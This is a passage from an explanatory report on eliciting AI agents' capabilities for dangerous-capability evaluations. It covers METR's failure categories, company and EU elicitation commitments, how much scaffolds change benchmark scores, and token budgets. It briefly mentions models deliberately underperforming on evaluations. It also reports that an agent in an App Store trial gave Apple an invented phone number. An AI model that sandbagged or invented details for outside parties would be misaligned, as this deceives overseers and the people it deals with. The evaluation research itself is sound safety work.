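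These changes affect which scaffolds METR tries and which tasks it sets, but they do not determine which corrections are fair. METR does not appear to have replaced its three categories of failure. In July 2026, NAAIMES was still directing evaluators of AI agents to METR's example protocol, along with newer guidance from other groups.

### The standard behind the categories

METR's categories imply that help is fair if it is general and supplies no knowledge about a particular task. Telling the model today's date qualifies, because the same sentence can go into every prompt. If a model fails because it lacked a hint for one particular task, METR treats that as a real failure, because no single piece of text added to all prompts could make up for the missing hint.

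Delegation problems between agents count as tradeoffs. Delegating work can make an important detail less obvious, but delegating too little can fill the context window. The best amount to delegate varies by task.

This standard applies to corrections made after a failure, so evaluators can still give a model knowledge in other ways. During development, they may try to make up for a model's lack of expertise by training it or improving its scaffold, and they keep the changes that still help on the test tasks. But they shouldn't read a failed test run, notice which fact the model needed, and add that fact to the prompt.

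Whether a fix counts as general also depends on the set of tasks. If a test contains only website flaws, evaluators could add a guide to attacking websites to every prompt, and it would look like a general fix. The same guide would be irrelevant to most tasks in a broad test of autonomy. Evaluators should therefore ask whether the text would still help outside the subject it covers. Otherwise, they could make any expert knowledge count as a general fix by testing only that subject.

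### Applying the standard to a team of agents

METR has not said which components of a specialised agent team count as elicitation. The judgements below extend its categories to teams like Zhu and colleagues', and METR might decide some of them differently. A component counts as elicitation if it is general and adds no knowledge of the task.

| Component | Closest entry in METR's lists | Verdict |
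|---|---|---|
| Separate contexts | Too little delegation, which fills the context window (tradeoff) | Pass |
| Role prompts | Missing advice (spurious if general, real if specific to a task) | Unclear |
| Topic documents | Lack of domain knowledge (real) | Fail |
| Specialist tools | An addition that helps on some tasks only (tradeoff) | Unclear |
| A planner's retries | Giving up with token budget left (spurious) | Pass, within a fixed total budget |

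Separate contexts give the model no information about attacking networks, and METR's minimum scaffold already includes some way to manage long tasks. Handovers between contexts are harder to judge. If one helper finds a password and leaves it out of its summary, the team has failed because of a tradeoff. The evaluators may pass the password on by hand only if they decided during development to patch failures of that kind. Otherwise, they should use the development set to improve the instructions for summaries and leave any later omissions uncorrected.

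Whether a role prompt counts as elicitation depends on its content. "Divide the task into steps and give each step to a helper" counts because it would suit almost any task, but a prompt that explains how to attack a login page does not. A prompt that names one type of flaw without explaining it is a borderline case, because it narrows the model's search but doesn't give it a method.

Zhu and colleagues also put details such as user accounts into their prompts. If people who attempted the same task had an account and the agent did not, METR would regard the missing account as a bug in the task, and supplying it would be fair.

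Topic documents don't count as elicitation because someone who understood the subject selected them for the model. The same pages would count if the model found them with its own browser, since a browser is a general tool. In Zhu and colleagues' ablations, removing the documents, the only component that clearly doesn't count, hurt performance less than removing the planner and manager.

A command line counts as elicitation for the same reason a browser does. A vulnerability scanner is harder to classify, because it is standard software but also contains other people's knowledge of security flaws. METR classes simple tool additions as tradeoffs if they would help on one task but could not feasibly be made for every task. Evaluators could therefore add a scanner during development and keep it for the test. If the ideal tool would take a lot of labour to create, METR counts its absence as a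 real failure. The absence of Incalmo's conventional programs, which turned a model's broad instructions into the steps of an attack, would probably have counted as a real failure until Singer and colleagues published them.

Retries count as elicitation when the planner follows a general instruction to try something else and the model chooses what to try. They don't count if a programmer's list of attacks determines what the planner tries next, because the list adds knowledge just as the documents do. The number of retries needs tuning on the development set, since METR treats giving up too easily and persisting too long as a tradeoff. Retries also give the team more attempts, so the total token budget has to stay the same.

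Instead of accepting or rejecting a team as a whole, evaluators can run it as built, run it again without the components that don't count as elicitation, and publish both scores. The lower score better reflects what the model contributes, although removing one component may stop the others from working properly.

### Checklists from government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its checklist in July 2025, according to its list of posts. As UK AISI summarises it, evaluators establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and record negative as well as positive results. They also detect and fix "egregious failures", check that the model uses external tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might improve its performance.

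The egregious failures in UK AISI's summary resemble METR's spurious ones, but the summary has no equivalent of METR's other categories. It counts multi-agent setups as elicitation regardless of what knowledge the roles contain, so a team of agents whose documents fail METR's standard could still count as elicitation for UK AISI. UK AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms, which seems a fair description of the field.

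Both approaches depend on someone reading the transcripts of what the agent did. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts for refusals, faults in tool use and distinctive ways models failed. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist on an online forum, adopts METR's term and recommends reading transcripts to find and fix spurious failures. It also allows many attempts when the threat model does, which supports the conclusion about retries as long as the evaluators count them.

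NAAIMES adds a stricter rule about data. Where possible, evaluators divide their test items into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand;
- a tuning set of about 70 to 80 per cent, for improving prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set of about 20 to 30 per cent, which they do not look at until the tuning is over.

NAAIMES presents the percentages as a rule of thumb, and wrote the guidance mainly for automatically graded questions. Agent tests often have too few tasks to split this way. Zhu and colleagues' study, for example, used 14 vulnerabilities. The evaluation set would contain three or four of them, and a single success would move the score by at least 25 percentage points.

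NAAIMES also accepts that elicitation need not aim for a model's best possible performance, but should bring out abilities to a level relevant to the question. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, that level depends largely on the attacker, and company frameworks start with the attacker.

### How much effort companies promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that seven of the twelve companies that had published such policies included a commitment on capability elicitation: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. These commitments mostly concern how hard the company will try to elicit capabilities and have little to do with METR's question of whether a fix is general.

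OpenAI aims to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract from a model. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, evaluators use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". They adjust these methods to the access people will have, for instance by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights.

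This wording does not exclude a scaffold that contains expert knowledge. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for cybersecurity partly in terms of a "tool-augmented model". When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached that threshold, it described what Astra could do "with the right tools and access". The finding was about Astra together with its tools, so OpenAI did not need to decide how much of the ability was Astra's own.

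OpenAI's rules may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and published a separate document on legal requirements in California and the European Union. By August, it was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Astra's September designation was still based on the existing framework.

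Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered requiring evaluators to put in more effort, adjusted for quality, than the motivated bad actor they use as a yardstick. They thought this would probably be too conservative and a poor use of time.

In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google DeepMind says it seeks to use suitable scaffolds and computing power so that it also assesses the systems people are likely to build with the model, given the specific threats. This could require more than the bad-actor test if ordinary software firms build better scaffolds than criminals do, since criminals can use those firms' products too.

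Google DeepMind also admits that other actors may put far more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk. The exception is AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than Google does. For that capability, it may use its own progress in speeding up research as evidence, in addition to tests. This is sensible because Google has a commercial incentive to get the best research performance from its models, an incentive no company has for harmful capabilities such as attacking hospitals.

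Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have an explicit rule about attackers. From October 2024, it required researchers to show that they could not elicit sufficiently useful results from a model, using resources that let them extrapolate to realistic attackers. The researchers tested models without the training that makes them refuse, and considered how much scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting could improve results.

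In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as substantially updated. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July and includes a safety roadmap, risk reports and provisions for external review. An outside reviewer of a risk report could ask much the same questions as METR's third party, including which failures the evaluators left unfixed and why.

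### Requirements in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, makes some of these promises common to all companies that sign its safety and security chapter. Signatories agree to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art. The techniques should minimise the risk of underestimating a model, including when it deliberately underperforms. Scaffolds, tools, extra computing, prompting and fine-tuning all count as elicitation.

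The Code also sets two minimums. Evaluators have to match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the relevant risk scenario, and the setting in which people will probably use the model, including its scaffolds and tools. If agent teams are common in products built on similar models, a company could not easily justify testing its new model only as a single agent. As NAAIMES notes, the Code also requires evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible.

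These rules have some legal force. A company can sign the Code to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. But the same study scored twelve frameworks against practices from other high-risk industries, and the median score was only 18 per cent. It criticises phrases such as "as appropriate" because they make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Google DeepMind's promise of "appropriate scaffolding" has this weakness, and "best presently-available" is only slightly easier to check.

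### The model's own ability and an attacker's results

These texts mix two standards. Under the own-ability standard, performance counts as elicited if it comes from something the model could already do, which depends on what the evaluators supplied. Under the attacker standard, it counts if a realistic attacker could obtain the same performance, which depends on what that attacker can find, build or buy.

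METR's guidelines use both an attacker standard and a standard based on the model's underlying capability. They aim to score the capabilities people could plausibly reach through post-training enhancement, which is close to the attacker standard, but their test for spurious failures refers to underlying capability. UK AISI similarly defines elicitation in terms of latent abilities, then recommends modelling attackers with different skills and resources. OpenAI's rule is almost entirely about attackers.

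The two standards can give different scores when a model lacks one easily obtained fact. Suppose the practice network has no internet connection, a common precaution against cheating, and the second computer has a default password printed in its manual. The team breaks into the first computer in all 20 runs but never gets further. Because the missing password is specific to this task, METR would class the failures as real, and the score would be 0 out of 20. A gang attacking a hospital with the same equipment would look up the password in the manual and add it to the planner's prompt. If the team then copied the file in 12 of 20 runs, the score under the attacker standard would be 12 out of 20 (60 per cent).

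The disagreement comes from METR's requirement that fixes be general. Generality matters for predicting how a model will perform across many tasks, but a gang attacking one hospital needs only a fix that works there, and it can tailor its scaffold to that hospital. METR's standard can therefore exclude the help that a targeted attacker would find easiest to supply.

An evaluation can also count a success that some attackers might be unable to reproduce. METR includes basic fine-tuning in its minimum, so a success that appears only after such fine-tuning would count as the model's own ability. Someone who can use the model only through a website, and can neither steal the weights nor fine-tune it, might be unable to get the same result. In this case, OpenAI's practice of adjusting fine-tuning to the expected level of access fits the attacker standard better.

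Deciding whether to release a model calls for the attacker standard, while forecasting how it will do in another scaffold calls for the own-ability standard. A drawback of the attacker standard is that evaluators could always add one more document or tool, so the threat model has to set the limit. A public manual and published team software belong in a test for the criminal gang, but custom attack programs that take specialists months to write belong only in a test for a much better-resourced attacker.

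## How much scaffolds change scores and how benchmarks deal with it

Published estimates of how much changing a scaffold affects scores range from almost zero to nearly 50 percentage points. The estimates vary partly because scaffolds matter more for some models and tasks than for others, but also because researchers compared different things and reported the results in different units.

### Percentage points, ratios and training compute

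The simplest unit for measuring an elicitation gap is the percentage point. If better elicitation raises a model's success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, the gap is 5 points and the ratio is 2. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent is also 5 points, but the ratio is only 1.06. Ratios make gains from a very low score look large, and they are undefined when the first score is zero, as the lone model's was on the practice network.

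A gain of a few percentage points near the top of the scale can make a large difference on long tasks. A model that gets each step of an attack right 95 per cent of the time completes 20 steps in a row in about 36 per cent of runs, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time does so in about 82 per cent.

Neither unit is much help in comparing different tests, because 10 points on a mathematics test may be easier to gain than 10 points on a test of factual knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the multiple of training compute (the computation used to train a model) that would have produced the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

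1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Measure its performance again with the enhancement, such as a scaffold or a set of tools.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach the second score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had no tools, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, even though GPT-3 took roughly 20 times as much compute to train (about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, compared with about 1.5 × 10²²). The compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. The exact figure is unknown because GPT-3 would have had to be larger to match Toolformer, and nobody knows by how much. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1 per cent of the original training compute.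 On translation, the tools brought no significant improvement, so the gain there was about 1.

Scaffolds can also produce large gains. GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a programming test when it ran in LATS, a scaffold that searches through a tree of possible actions. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train, so LATS improved GPT-3.5's score by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. But LATS used about 80 times as much compute per question.

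Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. The survey's data come from other people's papers, and none of its individual estimates is high-confidence.

A compute-equivalent gain can be large because the enhancement is powerful or because extra training compute does little to raise scores on the test. If a score rises by s points with every tenfold increase in training compute, an enhancement that adds g points has a gain of 10^(g/s). An enhancement that adds 20 points therefore has a gain of about 3 on a test where tenfold compute adds 40 points, and a gain of 100 on a test where tenfold compute adds only 10.

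The unit also can't be used when the bare model cannot do the task at all, so Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many scaffolds. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, which tried to extrapolate from such figures, lists the metric itself and an ill-defined "average task" among its serious limitations. A dangerous-capability evaluation is usually more informative if it reports scores on the relevant test with and without the scaffold, and the cost of getting from one to the other.

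### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In 2024, METR tried to measure how large its safety margins needed to be. It built six agents from GPT-4 and ran them on 195 tasks, which included programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, and METR had not used the tasks in its own development work.

The weakest agent used the base model, which had only been pre-trained, in a simple scaffold with a command line and Python. The next two agents kept that scaffold and used two successive versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had post-trained. For the last three, METR kept the newer version and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's tool-calling format, then added more tools and better prompts, and finally had the model propose eight actions at every step, with a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings choosing one.

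The base model succeeded on 5 per cent of tasks. OpenAI's post-training raised this to 30 per cent, about as large an improvement as METR saw when it replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. METR's own work raised the score to 38 per cent, but this 8-point gain was not statistically significant. The two higher scores each had a margin of error of 6 points. If those errors were independent, the 95 per cent interval for METR's contribution would run from just below zero to about 16 points.

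METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before they test it. More tentatively, it concluded that dramatic further gains are not easy to get once a developer has done this fine-tuning competently, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. It is easier to lower a score, as two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model.

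METR said its estimates could be too high because it had picked some groups of tasks after seeing an agent succeed on them, and because it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. They could also be too low, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface and left many obvious techniques untried. The tasks also weren't chosen to be dangerous. OpenAI had presumably put less work into harmful tasks than into ordinary office and programming ones, so easy improvements may have remained there.

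### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, made a similar comparison with much newer models. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, which has to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. Starace took 139 questions from its two easier levels, gave each model three attempts at every question, and registered the hypotheses in advance. The three scaffolds were:

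- a single agent that alternates between reasoning and acting;
- a team with a planner, an actor that uses the tools, and a rater that accepts the answer or sends it back;
- a planner that writes one plan without using tools, followed by an executor that carries it out.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder of the two levels, calculated from Starace's counts. It excludes runs cut short by a software fault that affected Anthropic's models.

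| Model | Single agent | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points across scaffolds, the most of any model, and a different model came first with each scaffold. Some of the leads are small for a test of 86 questions, but someone who saw only the first column would think Opus was 20 points behind GPT-5.5.

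The 28-point difference probably overstates the effect of the team structure on Opus's score. The single agent had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor instead. Opus's score differed by only about 1 point between these two scaffolds, which had identical tools. Organisation mattered more for Gemini and Haiku, whose scores differed by 11 and 26 points.

The software fault adds to the uncertainty because it affected the two structured scaffolds but not the single agent. If the affected runs are counted as wrong answers, Opus's gap falls to 14 points. The fault occurred in long runs, after the scaffold had removed old material. Long runs are probably harder than average, so leaving them out may inflate the structured scaffolds' scores. Starace also ran the models without extended reasoning, and a model that reasons at length before acting might have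 less need for a separate planner.

Extra compute probably doesn't explain the team's results. Averaged over the five models, the team made 9 tool calls per question on the harder level, compared with 22 for the single agent. The team also wrote about a third less text.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. This was true of the Claude models on the easier level, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but on the harder level the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus already answered 83 per cent of the easier questions as a single agent, which left little room for a better scaffold to raise its score. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that a strong model needs little elicitation, particularly on tasks near the limit of what it can do.

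### Working inefficiently and stopping early

An agent can score badly because it uses its budget poorly or because it stops with much of the budget unused. A June 2026 experiment measured these separately. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems a hidden judge would like. It could learn the judge's taste only by having poems scored, and it had a fixed budget of scores. The researchers measured how much the agent improved per score, which they called efficiency, and how much of the budget it used, which they called propensity.

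Adding a few sentences to the prompt made the agent more efficient. When the prompt said that near-perfect results were possible and gave general advice on how to search, the agent reached a better final result without using more scores. With GPT-5.5 as the agent and a budget of 1,000 scores, the statement about near-perfect results alone raised the normalised result from 0.133 to 0.412.

Making the agent continue was harder. When the scaffold told it to work harder after every submission, the agent wrote in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas or reached a plateau, with more than half of its budget left on average. When the scaffold withheld the final evaluation until the agent had used 95 per cent of the budget, the agent rescored large batches of prompts it had already tried. It worked better to hand over to a fresh copy of the agent after each submission, with a summary and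 all the saved files. This handover and the prompt together roughly doubled the result at every budget. A more complex team, in which a manager divided the budget among subagents, did not help.

The handover adds no knowledge of the task, so it would count as elicitation under METR's categories. The statement about near-perfect results is a less clear case, because it gives the agent true information it didn't have. The equivalent in the practice network would be telling the model that there is certainly a way in. A gang could put that sentence in its prompt without knowing whether it was true, so the attacker standard would allow it. Writing poetry for a judge is very different from attacking a hospital, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But evaluators can easily check how much of its token budget an agent had left when it gave up, and a large remainder is a reason to try again.

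### One common scaffold, the best for each model, or several

The designers of a benchmark have to decide which scaffolds to run. They have three main options.

| Design | What it makes fair | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| One common scaffold | Every model has the same tools, prompts and limits | How well each model would do in a scaffold that suited it |
| Each model's best scaffold | Every model can show its strengths | How much of a lead comes from extra work or computing |
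| Several scaffolds side by side | Readers can see how far the result depends on the scaffold | How the models would do in scaffolds nobody tried |

A common scaffold treats the models alike, but it may suit some better than others. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent in a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Papers often present differences of 2 to 4 points between models as meaningful progress, so a change of scaffold can matter more than the differences they report. In Starace's results, the ranking of the models depends on whether they share a scaffold. GPT-5.5 leads Gemini by 7 points and Opus by 20 when all three use the single agent. When each model uses its best scaffold, Gemini leads at 86 per cent, followed by Opus at 84 and GPT-5.5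 at 82.

The best-scaffold design is closer to how people use the models, but nobody can be sure each model received equal effort. A developer has an incentive to work harder on its own model than on a competitor's. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* compares developers' own scores on another programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, with scores from OpenHands, a public scaffold. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 per cent in Anthropic's setup and 77.6 in OpenHands, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2 in Google's and 74.2 in OpenHands. The survey attributes the differences to prompts, extra computing and ways of choosing among candidate answers. Choosing the highest of several scores also favours lucky results, unless evaluators retest the winner on new tasks.

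A common scaffold can be simple. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 per cent in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, less than a percentage point below its score in OpenHands.

Running a benchmark with several scaffolds shows whether the choice matters, and sometimes it hardly does. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task explained 32 per cent of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7 per cent and the scaffold 0.3 per cent. These percentages make the effects look smaller than they are, because each run can only succeed or fail and so results vary a lot by chance. If half of all runs succeed, the total variance is 0.25, and the shares for scaffold and model correspond to standard deviations of about 2.7 percentage points between scaffolds and 8 between models.

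The scaffold had a larger effect on token use in that study. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, compared two models in three scaffolds and similarly found that the scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a substantial one on running time. No scaffold was consistently best for both models.

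Scaffolds can also cause spurious failures. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two of the scaffolds gave agents a different version of a supporting program than the grader used, which crashed the grader in 13 trials.

Small comparisons of scaffolds are especially hard to interpret. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's score varied by up to 0.267 (four tasks) between scaffolds, and the models' ranking depended on the scaffold. But chance variation from running each task only once was about 0.133 (two tasks), so much of the difference between scaffolds could be noise.

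### Why more tasks do not fix a ranking

Most benchmark designers try to make their results more reliable by adding tasks. This does not help when the uncertainty comes from the scaffold, as Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show with a formula. Suppose evaluators test every model on n tasks in each of a scaffolds. The reliability of the resulting ranking of models is

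M / (M + T/n + S/a + E/(n × a))

- M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds.
- T is the variance that arises because some models suit particular tasks.
- S is the variance that arises because some models suit particular scaffolds.
- E is the remaining variation between individual runs.

Reliability runs from 0 to 1. As the number of tasks, n, grows, the terms with T and E shrink towards zero, but S/a stays the same. If M and S are equal, reliability cannot rise above 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.8 with four, however many tasks the evaluators add.

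Hardy and colleagues measured the reliability of nine agent benchmarks, using 29,923 runs in total. The benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold very reliably (0.935 to 0.994), but their reliability for ranking the models themselves was much lower (0.148 to 0.841). Adding similar tasks, even infinitely many, would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

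They also estimated how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds would match. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the 95 per cent interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. They advise testing models in several scaffolds when comparing models, and treating the scaffold as part of the product when choosing a product.

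### A ranking can be right when every score is too low

Hardy and colleagues add that a benchmark can rank models reliably without giving reliable scores. Scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they analyzed. This is a serious problem for dangerous-capability evaluations, because a capability threshold is a level of capability, not a place in a ranking.

For *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 353 programs with planted security flaws and asked agents to find and repair the flaws without breaking the programs. They tested nine models in two general-purpose scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and Terminus-2. GLM-5.3 came first in both, scoring 26.91 per cent in one and 28.33 per cent in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol came second and DeepSeek-V4 Pro third in both, while GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral Small stayed below 12 per cent. Luo and colleagues conclude that the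 scaffold changed the scores but not the broad ranking.

For GLM-5.3, the change meant 100 repaired programs instead of 95, which could easily be chance. The leading models also scored close together, so their exact order is uncertain. But the top and bottom models were nearly 20 points apart, a gap reliable enough to guide a choice between GLM-5.3 and Mistral Small for this work.

The same results would be poor evidence that a capability is absent, because two scaffolds with the same weakness can produce the same ranking while understating every model's ability. Suppose a regulator set a threshold of 40 per cent on this test. All nine models score below it in both scaffolds. If a team with specialised security tools then raised every model's score by 15 points, the ranking would stay the same, but GLM-5.3 would be over the threshold.

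An evaluation can be useful for safety even if it compares models unfairly. If evaluators spend a month on the scaffold for a new model and a day on each of the others, the scores don't rank the models fairly. But a low score for the new model is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability than it would be after only a day of work.

### How often papers state their conditions

Readers can judge how far to trust a score only if the researchers describe the setup. *Frontier Lag*, which first appeared in May 2026, audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. Its September revision reports that, among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2 per cent of abstracts and 21.2 per cent of full texts stated whether the mode was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6 per cent of full texts stated whether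 the model had access to them.

Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18 per cent) disclosed every setting that applied to their model. The share rose from 0.60 per cent of papers from 2023 to 3.00 per cent of those from 2026. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models the researchers had tested.

The audit had machine-readable full texts for only about a quarter of the papers, and it used a language model to extract the details. Its figures measure disclosure, so they do not show that the undisclosed setups were poor. It covers only academic papers, not the safety tests that AI companies run before release.

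*Frontier Lag* illustrates what missing details could hide by taking a score of 80.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and applying nine downgrades, such as removing tools and using a simpler scaffold. The score falls to 9.9 per cent. This figure is only illustrative, because six of the nine steps are estimates and the three measured steps also switch to an older model. The audit proposes that researchers use a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, to report details such as the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold.

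### Helping an agent past incidental obstacles

Even a well-documented benchmark can understate an agent's abilities if the agent gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors). Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose that evaluators also run a few long, realistic tasks, step in when an agent meets such an obstacle, and read the record of the run closely instead of relying on a single score. Stepping in by hand is impractical across hundreds of benchmark tasks but easy with one or two.

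In the first trial, Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. It wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times. Four of the interventions were unavoidable, because either Apple's rules required a person or the scaffold's software had crashed. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of where its login details were. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

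Human help can inflate the result, because a person who steps in five times may supply the ability the test is meant to measure. The test will still be reported as an AI publishing an app. Evaluators also decide for themselves which obstacles are incidental. Kapoor and colleagues accept that undocumented help can exaggerate an agent's independence, and they describe their own treatment of the software crash as a judgement call.

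Kapoor and colleagues reply that evaluators should record when, why and how people stepped in, and publish the logs so that others can reach a different verdict. In this run, the logs also revealed that the agent had given Apple an invented phone number, which a simple record of success would have missed. They also want to know what agents can do under favourable conditions, because abilities that need such conditions today may soon be widespread. They describe this as finding an upper bound, but a success establishes a lower bound, in this case on what the agent and its helpers can do together.

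Whether it is fair for evaluators to help an agent past a CAPTCHA depends on the threat model. A criminal gang using the model to attack a hospital could solve the CAPTCHA itself in seconds, so a test that fails the model at that point would understate the danger. But if the worry is an AI system acting without human accomplices, getting past the CAPTCHA is part of the task, and evaluators should not help.

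## How the computing budget of a test changes the result

Evaluators have to stop every run at some point, usually when the model has used up its token budget. Where they set that limit can change the score even if the model, the scaffold and the tasks stay the same. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, as distinct from the computing used to train it.

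An agent with more tokens can take more steps, reason longer before each one, check its work, and go back when an approach fails. It can also waste the extra tokens. The lone model in the practice network would have gained nothing from a larger budget if it had kept repeating the same useless command.

Budgets for agents often reach tens of millions of tokens, mainly because the model rereads the record of the run at every step. Rereading a 100,000-token record at each of 500 steps uses 50 million tokens.

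Evaluators can put those 50 million tokens into one long attempt or divide them among ten attempts of 5 million each. If each short attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Dividing the budget helps most when a model tends to commit early to a wrong idea, because each attempt starts fresh. But long attempts help most when the task has many steps, and if the attack takes at least 30 million tokens, only the long attempt can succeed.

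### The UK AI Security Institute's experiment

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured these effects for UK AISI on seven benchmarks. Their main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic's Opus series and three from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The models took five tests:

- Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks;
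- SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark;
- FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems;
- HealthBench Hard, which grades answers in medical conversations;
- Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert questions in many subjects.

They added results that UK AISI had already collected on hacking. Ten models had attempted 71 separate tasks, each of which required breaking into something and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Five models had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. Twelve models took part in total, but only two took every test.

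Every model in the main experiment ran in the same simple scaffold, alternating reasoning with actions. The budget was 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced its earlier steps with a summary it wrote. The model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but a separate model ended the attempt after judging three or more consecutive answers equivalent. The hacking tests used a similar setup with larger budgets of 50 million tokens for the separate tasks and up to 100 million for The Last Ones.

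In the main experiment, each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts, the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other five, the scaffold confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

### Success curves and the plateau rule

McFadyen and colleagues present their results as success curves, which show how the average score rises with the number of tokens used. Each attempt counts as zero until the model first reaches its best score for that attempt, and as that score from then on. The height of the curve at t tokens is the average of these values over all attempts.

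Suppose a model makes four attempts at the practice network. Three succeed, after 3 million, 12 million and 40 million tokens, and the fourth fails. The curve rises to 25 per cent at 3 million tokens, 50 per cent at 12 million and 75 per cent at 40 million. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would report a success rate of 25 per cent.

These curves can never fall, because a model still gets credit if it finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. The curves therefore show the best answer a model can find, which may be better than the one it would settle on.

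To decide whether a curve has flattened, they calculate its growth at the largest budget tested:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The gain g equals [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2, where y(cap) is the score at the largest budget and y(cap/2) is the score at half that budget. Dividing by log₁₀ 2, about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If g is below 1 percentage point, the curve is treated as having reached a plateau.

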